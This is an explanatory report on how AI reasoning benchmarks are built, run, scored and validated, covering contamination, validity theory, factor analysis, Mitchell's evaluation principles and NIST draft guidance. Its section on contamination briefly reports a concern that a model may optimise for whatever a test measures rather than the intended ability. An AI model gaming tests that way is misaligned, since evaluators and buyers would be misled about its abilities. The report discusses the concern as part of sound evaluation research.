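# How AI reasoning ability should be measured, and who should verify the results

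## How AI reasoning is tested and who relies on the scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Early benchmarks covered narrow jobs such as sorting photographs into categories. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt any task that can be put into words, so newer benchmarks test broader abilities, including reasoning. Developers quote the results when they release a model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) observes that announcements and technical reports for new models usually present progress in reasoning as a percentage of correct answers.

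Models can now reason well enough to help settle problems that defeated mathematicians for generations. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps a day later with several proof checkers.

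So whether AI reasoning exists is largely settled. The open question is how to measure it and compare one model with another. A theorem is of little use for either because it doesn't provide a failure rate, and a hospital choosing between two models learns almost nothing from it. Four days after Alpöge's announcement, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of elementary tasks on which leading models still make mistakes, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

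### Why reasoning is harder to test than arithmetic

Nobody can observe an ability directly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the word *construct* for the ability a researcher cares about and *task* for what the model actually does, from which the researcher infers the ability. Its worked example is arithmetic. To find out whether a model can do maths, a researcher picks the multiplication of three-digit integers as the task, writes 1,000 questions of the form "Calculate X * Y =", and counts the share of correct products. A computer can draw fresh questions from 810,000 possible pairs and mark them without error, and everyone agrees that the questions call for multiplication. (Whether multiplication can stand for maths in general is another matter.)

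A model can often answer a "reasoning" question correctly without reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with items from well-known benchmarks. One asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Answering it takes memorisation, because a person who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not work it out. Another says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and offers "populated areas" among the options. This one takes only an association between words, which Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension. They reserve "reasoning" for items like a third, in which a report finds that a special programme helped the young children in a study and concludes that it would help all children. The test-taker has to identify the flaw in this argument, which is that the investigators did not know that many of those children had already had other schooling.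 Correct answers to all three kinds of item count equally in a percentage score.

What, then, would count as reasoning? Test builders work with several definitions, and they lead to different tests.

The most common measure in practice is **correct answers on new problems**, as in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium built it because models had scored above 90% on popular older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Scale AI describes the exam as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, but a single percentage cannot separate the two. A refined edition, HLE-Diamond, now divides 1,000 questions evenly between "reasoning" and "knowledge".

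Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as **multi-step search**. A system starts from a question *x* and moves through a chain of intermediate states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, stopping at the first state *s*ₖ that passes a test for having reached the goal, *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1. This is a search because both the next step and the stopping point depend on the results of earlier steps. A system that always runs the same five operations in the same order is not reasoning by this definition, even if all its answers are correct. Someone who holds this view will want to see the steps as well as the answer, and will usually look for them in the model's *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces before answering. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then give 408.

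A third definition is **transfer to unfamiliar tasks**. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* ranks systems by how well they adapt to new interactive environments. It plots the score against the cost per task because ARC Prize regards efficiency as part of intelligence. A model can do well under one definition and poorly under another. For example, long practice on olympiad problems might help a model solve a new olympiad paper but be of little use in an unfamiliar game.

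### From a question to a published percentage

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The wording of each question and its four options are fixed, but whoever runs the test decides most of the rest. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tests models and tracks their progress, describes these choices in detail.

The tester first puts the question into a prompt. One common testing program adds "Let's think step by step". Another tells the model to finish with a line that reads "Answer:" and a letter. The tester also sets the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The defaults in popular programs range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically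 significant. With only 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points from the choice of questions alone.

The tester then sends the question to the model, usually over the internet to a company that hosts it. Epoch AI found that this step was the biggest source of variation in scores for models that anyone can download and host. Some hosts cut answers off early. In one case, Amazon's service did not receive the correct setting for how hard gpt-oss should think, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Other requests fail entirely. Epoch AI counted those as wrong answers in this experiment to expose the hosts' faults. Artificial Analysis, a commercial tester, tries each request up to 30 times and then has a person look at any that still fail, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

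Some tests require only text from the model, such as an answer to a multiple-choice question, while others require it to act, for instance by repairing a fault in real software. To act, the model needs a *harness* (Epoch AI calls it a scaffold), which is the software around it that sets its memory, tools, prompts and number of attempts. A harness might let a model run its own code and read the error messages before submitting a repair. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

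On GPQA Diamond, a short program grades each answer by searching the model's text for the letter of the chosen option. If the letter does not appear in the required form, the model gets no credit, even if it chose the right option. Epoch AI recorded averages of 13% to 15% for three older models on this test, where blind guessing would earn 25%. Free-form answers need more flexible grading, and testers now tend to use another AI model for it. For Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis has a grader model compare each answer with the reference answer. The choice of grader can shift the score noticeably. Artificial Analysis warns that its results on GDP.pdf, a test of work with long documents, are not comparable with those of the test's makers, who use a different grader and feed in the documents differently.

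Finally, the tester turns the marks into a percentage. The usual rule is *pass@1*, the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt. To reduce the effect of chance, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes the mean with its standard error. A stricter rule gives credit only when a model succeeds every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote their elementary tasks in families of four related prompts. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeat and variant. The lower figure probably matters more to someone who plans to run a model unattended thousands of times a day.

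Many readers never see even that percentage, because testers combine it with other scores in an index. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index, so the 500 questions labeled "reasoning" count for about 5%, though other tests in the index surely require reasoning too.

With so many choices, two careful testers can get different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI blamed differences in settings but could not say which ones, because testers often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. Such gaps are not universal, since Epoch AI found in *Why benchmarking is hard* that developers' scores on this benchmark do match independent runs.

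### Contamination, saturation and hidden questions

Even a well-run test can mislead if its questions or answers reached the model beforehand, usually through its training data. This is called *contamination*. For example, someone posts an exam question on a forum, a developer trains a model on the forum's pages, and the model later recalls the answer. Nwadike and colleagues also describe a subtler form, in which the model has practised on many similar problems. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason its way through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by something like muscle memory, even if that exact problem is new. Outsiders can seldom rule out either form because developers train on enormous and often secret collections of text.

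The standard defence is a *held-out set*, meaning test questions that the owner keeps from the public and, as far as possible, from developers. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, a test of office work in simulated business software, and Epoch AI has published only a handful of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics. Owners cannot always keep the questions from developers, because testing a model that only its developer hosts means sending the questions to that developer's computers. Epoch AI notes that when a model has other hosts, evaluators with private benchmarks sometimes prefer them for this reason.

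*Saturation* is the point at which top models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Epoch AI describes the relation between ability and score as an S-curve. Models far below a test's level of difficulty score no better than chance, scores rise with ability around that level, and models far above it all score near 100%. MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, became saturated some time ago. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, gives scores of 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 92.3% for its successor o1. The article also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, to explain that the last few points mean little because large test sets contain wrong answer keys. GPQA has since become saturated too. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares an entire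 type of benchmark obsolete, namely text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours.

Hobbhahn also told Pillay he worried that developers have an incentive to train on the test, or that a model may optimise for whatever the test measures instead of what its makers intended. Both are examples of *optimising against a test*, which means raising the score by means that do not raise the ability equally. This can happen without any dishonesty. A team that keeps adjusting a harness until a benchmark score goes up may have improved very little else.

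### Who produces the scores and who uses them

Developers test their own models and publish the results at release, when a high score helps them most. Benchmark owners also publish scores. ARC Prize runs a leaderboard for its own puzzles and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Epoch AI tests models on its own benchmarks and other people's, and lets the public read many of the models' answers in full. Its funding comes mainly from philanthropic grants. Scale AI, a co-owner of Humanity's Last Exam, is in a more awkward position because it sells data and tests to the developers whose models the exam ranks.

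Artificial Analysis is one of the commercial testers, which run many companies' models under one set of rules. Like Epoch AI, it is a *third-party evaluator*: an organisation that tests a model but neither developed it nor is owned by its developer. Governments also test models. In late 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined skills in biology, cybersecurity and software development and the strength of safeguards, so their findings are more about safety than about reasoning in general. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told Pillay that running one test on one model could cost between $1,000 and $10,000, and that building the test costs far more.

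Buyers' reliance on the scores is harder to judge than that of other users. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes scores tailored to law, health care and finance, which suggests that buyers want them. But Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the consultancy's own survey of 820 decision-makers, in which productivity gains (55%) and lower costs (51%) were the leading measures of success with AI. Buyers may well use benchmark scores to make a shortlist and then judge the AI by the results they get from it.

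Investors use scores more openly. In a research note on Anthropic's expected share listing, PitchBook (2026) gave the company's competitive position a high rating, citing in part its 10.6-point lead over OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test. The same note gives such leads a half-life of six to twelve months and puts more weight on how hard it is for customers to switch. On the related SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness but not the model can produce a gap about as large as Anthropic's lead.

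Regulators have begun to require model tests by law, as in the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also voluntarily promised to hold back a model or reduce its risks if tests find especially worrying harms.

All of these users depend on choices they mostly cannot see, which raises three questions. What should a test of reasoning measure, when a right answer can come from memory, association or search? How can testers keep the measure sound once developers know what is on the test and stand to gain or lose money from the result? And who should check the scores? An outsider might only rerun a public test or might carry out a full *audit*, which uses non-public information to compare a developer's claims and practices with a standard.

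## What measurement theory says a score can support

For more than a century, schools and psychologists have measured abilities that can't be observed directly. The theory they developed centres on *validity*, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which applies this theory to AI, quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so judging a benchmark requires knowing what someone wants to conclude from it.

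In September 2025 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a version of the argument for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The brief reduces the longer paper to three steps: establish exactly what someone is claiming, find out what they tested, and judge whether the two match.

### Matching the claim to the test

A claim based on a score may concern a construct, such as reasoning, or a *criterion*, which people can measure directly. "This model can serve as a calculator" is a claim about a criterion, accuracy at arithmetic, so a good arithmetic score supports it. "This model reasons about mathematics like a human expert" is a claim about a construct. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems gives that claim only partial support because, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, expert reasoning also takes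 common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

The further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* gives an example of a claim that goes only slightly further, which is that a model that solves olympiad problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra problems, since olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. But the olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students and does not require linear algebra. Even a small inference therefore needs checking, which in this case is easy to do by giving the model the textbook problems.

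To judge the match, the brief uses five kinds of validity, each with its own question.

| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? |
| Criterion | Do its scores agree with a known, validated standard? |
| Construct | Does it truly measure the intended ability? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? |
| Consequential | Does the test take account of what happens when people interpret and use the scores? |

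Some claims need much less evidence than others. A claim only that a model will do well on more questions of the same type mainly needs evidence of content and external validity. Using the score to predict a different result, such as a mark in a medical exam, also requires evidence that the score correlates with that result. Claims about reasoning need evidence of all five kinds of validity.

### What a GPQA score can support

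Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as an example, the science test whose 198-question Diamond subset appeared above. The full version has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and PhD-level experts get only 65% right. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it presented GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. People make at least three claims based on a high score, each broader than the last.

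The narrowest claim is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. GPQA mostly supports this. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the test covers specialised knowledge. Criterion and construct validity are hardly an issue because the test directly measures what is claimed. External validity is less certain than the brief suggests. The brief says GPQA has shown that results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but *Measurement to Meaning*, the paper it is based on, calls this unverified because the results have not been compared with those from other multiple-choice science tests. On consequential validity, the brief suggests that the benchmark's makers could publish guidance against treating a high score as proof of all-round expertise in the three sciences.

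There is too little evidence for the broader claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across the specialised sciences. Construct validity is weak because three subjects in a single format cannot represent scientific knowledge in general, and choosing between four options may not take much analysis. Adding medicine, engineering and open-ended questions would strengthen it. Criterion validity is also incomplete. The experts' scores provide a standard of comparison, but the GPQA paper contains no evidence that a high score predicts success on anything else, such as real graduate exams.

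GPQA scores largely fail to support the broadest claim, that the model has a general ability to reason. The test does not cover diverse types of reasoning (content validity). Its makers did not compare its scores with those on established reasoning tests (criterion validity) or show that they carry over to logic puzzles or philosophical arguments (external validity). Misreading the scores could also do harm, for instance if an employer replaced staff with a system that is good only at structured multiple-choice problems (consequential validity).

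Construct validity matters most for this claim, and *Measurement to Meaning* divides it into three parts. *Structural* validity requires the parts of the test to reflect the parts of the ability, and it is unclear whether science questions do that for reasoning. *Convergent* validity requires scores to rise and fall with those on other tests of reasoning, which the GPQA paper did not check. *Discriminant* validity requires scores not to track something else, such as memorised facts. GPQA's creators made some attempt to check this by having non-experts try the questions with access to Google, but their time limits make them hard to compare with an AI model.

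An unsupported claim may still be true. *Measurement to Meaning* considered only the evidence in the original GPQA paper and describes its own ratings as subjective. A model with a high GPQA score may reason superbly, but showing this requires other evidence, such as a new mathematical proof.

The brief recommends requiring developers of AI systems for critical areas such as health care to state, before deployment, which claims about the system's abilities their tests are designed to support and why the tests are valid evidence for them. This would be a small burden on developers, and it would make them defend in their own words any claim that a science quiz score shows "reasoning". But the brief does not say who should judge these explanations, and a developer could comply with a bad argument. *Measurement to Meaning* goes further by proposing a joint review with outside auditors and relevant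 experts. It also calls for independent replication where mistakes could do serious harm, as in medical triage, and accepts lighter evidence for puzzle games.

### Inferring abilities from many tests

Establishing convergent or discriminant validity takes more than one test. If two maths benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, AI models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and the two should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If all three correlate equally, there is no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability, only of being good at benchmarks. Psychologists use such patterns to estimate underlying abilities. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of the brief, argues in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) that AI needs a similar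 approach.

The standard tool is the *latent factor model*, which in its simplest form is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of one AI model's scores, and *f* is a much shorter list of its hidden abilities, or factors. *L* is a table of weights showing how much each factor contributes to each test, and *e* is error peculiar to a test, for instance from confusing instructions. Researchers know only *x*. A computer uses the scores of many AI models to estimate the values that would best explain the correlations between tests. If one factor has a weight of 0.8 on one maths test, 0.7 on another and 0.1 on the geography quiz, a researcher has some grounds for naming it "mathematical ability", but that name is the researcher's interpretation.

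*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes two earlier attempts to apply this method to AI. In 2023 Ryan Burnell's team analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they labelled "language modeling", "reasoning" and "comprehension". The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models, looking for the abilities listed in a well-known theory of human cognition. They could not get an acceptable fit, so they used a statistical model with a general factor that influenced every test and accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

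Kearns suspected that this general factor was really model size. Larger AI models do better at almost everything, and human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count. To test this suspicion, Kearns took the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm, and made two changes to the standard method.

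One change was to let size influence the hidden abilities directly. The other was to allow for the S-shaped relation between ability and score. Kearns replaced each score *b* with a rescaled version of log[(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *b*)], where *c* is the score expected from guessing. Gains near the top of the scale then count for more, because they are harder to achieve. On a yes-or-no task, where *c* is 0.5, going from 75% to 85% counts as a gain of 0.85, and going from 85% to 95% counts as a gain of 1.35.

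Without these changes, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it correlated fairly closely with size (*R*² = 0.47). With both changes, there were three substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, but the results do not quite show this. A version with the S-curve but without the size variable produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to account for most of the change. All three new factors still correlate with size, and the usual measures of fit give conflicting results on whether including size improves the model.

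Kearns also tested whether the inferred abilities could predict high scores on a hidden task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18, used the bottom 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how those abilities relate to it, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the best existing method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task. But both methods, which combine many tests, predicted scores far better than model size alone.

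None of the factors corresponds to reasoning. One gives most weight to counting, simple parsing and detecting sentiment. Another combines sarcasm and common-sense causal judgement with logical deduction, and a third covers tasks with several steps, such as tracking shuffled objects. The data also have limits. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025 because its tests had become obsolete. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their AI models as redundant, but Kearns kept every model with complete results, so the 4,395 models probably include many near-copies.

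Another option is to start from a list of human abilities, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do in a Google DeepMind framework for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. This makes AI easier to compare with people, but Ilić and Gignac could not fit human categories, which is a reason for caution. Researchers also disagree about what they are looking for, and statistics cannot settle that disagreement. At the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, participants showed their views on provocative statements by where they stood in the room. There was almost no consensus on how to define reasoning in AI, or on whether it exists as a core property of these systems.

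### Lessons from infants and animals

Correlations between scores also reveal little about how a test-taker arrived at the answers. People who study babies and animals have long faced this problem because they cannot ask their subjects to explain themselves. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, draws on their methods in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It sets out six principles:

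1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things. A monkey that appears to be smiling is terrified.
2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments that could reveal another explanation.
3. Create new variations of the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a result.
5. Distinguish performance (what the test-taker does on the test) from competence (the underlying ability).
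6. Analyse the errors, and treat negative results as worth having.

Mitchell thinks the principle about control experiments may be the most important. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Official investigators declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

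Research on infants shows how long such checking can take. In 2007, psychologists showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill, helped by a second puppet and pushed down by a third. They reported that the babies preferred the helper. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original lead author disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

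AI researchers rarely use such careful controls, but the controls can be simple. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes a system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers withheld the diagrams, the system could still answer the questions because their wording revealed the answers.

Mitchell's group applied the principles about mechanism and competence to ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three leading models of the time and asked them to state the rule as well as produce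 the grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers that stood for colours. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the grids right in this form, compared with 73% for people.

According to Mitchell's essay, when the AI models produced a correct grid, they stated the rule the puzzle's designer intended about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

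When the models received the puzzles as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, and o3 scored less than 7% without extra tools. But many of the rules they gave were right, and they failed partly because they misjudged the grid's dimensions. Accuracy alone therefore understated the models' ability at abstraction when they worked from pictures, whereas it overstated that ability when they worked from numbers.

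This is good evidence against relying on accuracy alone, though the comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people saw colours and couldn't have been misled by the numbers. Beger and colleagues also had to judge by hand which rules counted as intended, and a stated rule might not be the one a model used. But they found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct.

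### Does a useful prediction need a theory?

One could argue that if a score predicts how well a model will do a job, it doesn't matter whether it measures "reasoning". The education researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen made a similar argument about tests in general in 2007, and *Measurement to Meaning* largely accepts it. On this view, if olympiad scores reliably predict linear algebra scores, using them for that purpose is valid even if nobody can define the underlying ability. ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, offers some support, because training methods that improved scores on it also tended to produce better models for other tasks. This fits poorly with Mitchell's view that benchmark scores rarely predict real-world ability, a claim for which the essay gives no overall figures.

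Developers and buyers often assume the prediction holds without testing it. The GPQA paper did not show that scores on the test predict anything beyond the test itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence from Meimandi and colleagues that tests of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims they are used to justify. Radiology is a well-known example of a prediction that went wrong. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. AI systems later beat doctors on benchmarks, but ten years after his prediction there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a job is more than a series of well-defined tasks.

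A prediction that has held up so far can also fail when conditions change. This is a particular risk with general-purpose models, which people use in ways that no tester has tried. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* takes its title from a term for the unevenness of AI's abilities. The more uneven they are, the less a model's success at one task predicts its success at the next. Gemini's rule for the ConceptARC puzzle fit the examples but failed on the new grid. Someone who checked only the fit would have expected the rule to work, while someone who knew the rule could have predicted the failure. In the same way, but on a larger scale, a theory of what a test measures gives people some idea of when to stop trusting the score.

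Measurement can come before theory. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, compare AI testing with the history of the thermometer. Early thermometers gave different readings, and efforts to calibrate them led to a better understanding of temperature. They suggest that AI testers could make similar progress by comparing a model's scores before release with what happens afterwards. For example, if a model writes code that works but users often misunderstand it, testers could start to measure how readable the code is.

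So the objection holds for narrow uses. A hospital does not need a theory of reasoning if it tests a model on its own past cases and keeps checking the results once doctors start using it. A developer that advertises reasoning needs such a theory because its claim is about the construct itself. A regulator who has to judge a model before release also needs one, because there are no real-world results yet to compare with the score.

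## What reviews of existing tests found, and the standards proposed in response

GPQA's creators did not show that their test measures general reasoning, and few other benchmark makers have done much better. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. (Kearns also wrote the thesis on hidden abilities described above.) Since the review came out in November 2025, the American standards agency and a network of government institutes have published guidance on running and reporting such tests.

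### The review of 445 benchmarks

The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dating from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to discard papers that did not deal with models' abilities, did not report results on a benchmark of their own, or needed audio or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these by hand and kept the 445 that met the same criteria and introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

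The experts broke each benchmark down into the ability it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring rule and the claims in its paper. For example, GSM8K, a popular benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve short school maths word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the answer key. One expert answered 21 questions about each paper, such as how the test items were chosen.

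About 18.5% of the benchmarks tested reasoning. Bean and colleagues give these figures for the whole set:

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
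| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Although 78.2% of the tests came with a definition of the ability they were meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were of abilities whose meaning researchers dispute. Only 35.2% of the tests were compared with similar ones, even though this is the basic check of convergent validity.

Many authors also used whatever questions were easiest to get, a practice known as *convenience sampling*. The paper's recommendations give the share as 27.0%, but according to its results, that figure covers only those that relied partly on convenience samples. Another 12.3% used nothing else, which brings the total to 39.3%.

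These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also measures only what authors reported, and a benchmark without error bars may still rank models correctly. It leaves out tests that companies released without peer review and anything newer than 2024, such as Humanity's Last Exam.

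### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They would change a reasoning test as follows:

1. Define the ability. The test's makers would have to choose a definition of reasoning and state what it leaves out. If there is no agreed definition, they can at least say what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised answer. If the ability has several parts, each part should get its own score.
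2. Measure only that ability. A question can defeat a good reasoner who lacks a fact or gets the answer format wrong. Testers would check separately whether the model knows the necessary facts and can follow the format, and then adjust the score or allow another try.
3. Choose representative questions. AIME, a maths competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them says little about how it handles awkward numbers. Testers would instead define the full range of problems and sample from it, for example at random. They would also reword some questions, because models are sensitive to phrasing.
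4. Acknowledge the limits of reused material. A reasoning test built from older questions would explain every change and report scores on both versions.
5. Prepare for contamination. The makers would hold back some questions and check whether their sources were likely to be in training data. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun a programme that grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.
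6. Use statistics to compare models. Every score would come with a margin of error, and the makers would justify the number of questions.
7. Analyse the errors. If a model fails a logic puzzle because it misread a table, the puzzle is partly a reading test.
8. Justify the test's validity. The makers would explain each step from the definition of reasoning to the final claim, including, for instance, why they chose multiple-choice questions when models can game them.

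Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, which does well on several points. Its creators wrote new problems, had people check them, and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not hide good reasoning. They did not analyse errors or hold back questions, though, and models score much lower on new problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that anyone who uses it as evidence of "logical reasoning" needs to explain the connection.

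They do not expect any benchmark to satisfy the whole checklist, and suggest that benchmark developers publish their answers in an appendix, with a reason for each item they skip. They did not test whether benchmarks that follow the checklist predict real performance better than those that don't. The case for the checklist comes from measurement theory and known failures.

### The American draft guidance

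The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its own draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. The draft was produced by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), which also tests leading models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, whether it develops models, uses them or tests them for others. It covers only tests that a computer can score, and it divides evaluation into three stages.

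The first stage is to decide what to measure and choose a benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should write down the ability they want to assess, how they will use the results, and whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy. For example, a buyer who wants a model to analyse contracts would have to record a score on science questions as a proxy. The draft also advises that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers, and less well for subjective tasks or those that involve people.

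The second stage is to design and run the test. Under the draft's design principles, a test should allow comparison between models, resemble real use, control costs, and get good performance out of the model. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes their scores comparable, but the prompt may suit one model better than another. Letting a model reason for longer usually raises both its score and the cost. Smith considers internet access an especially important choice, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. The draft also covers tracking results and finding bugs.

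The third stage is to analyse and report the results. Evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors, share test details, and limit their claims to what the test covered. The draft warns that the usual error bars may not account for factors such as prompt format. It also encourages evaluators to publish results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts of what the model did. Such details might have explained the gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

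The comment period closed on March 31, 2026. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's announcements still contained no final version. The centre has meanwhile moved on to other drafts. The newest, on how much AI improves what people can do, is open for comment until February 22, 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Reliability and discrimination

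Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's three-stage structure but objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy. Suppose two models each solve 70% of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each task on any try. If each model tries every task five times, the first solves 70 tasks on all five tries, but the second solves only about 17 on all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A company could avoid giving the first model the 30 tasks it can't do, but it couldn't avoid the second model's failures this way because they could occur on any task.

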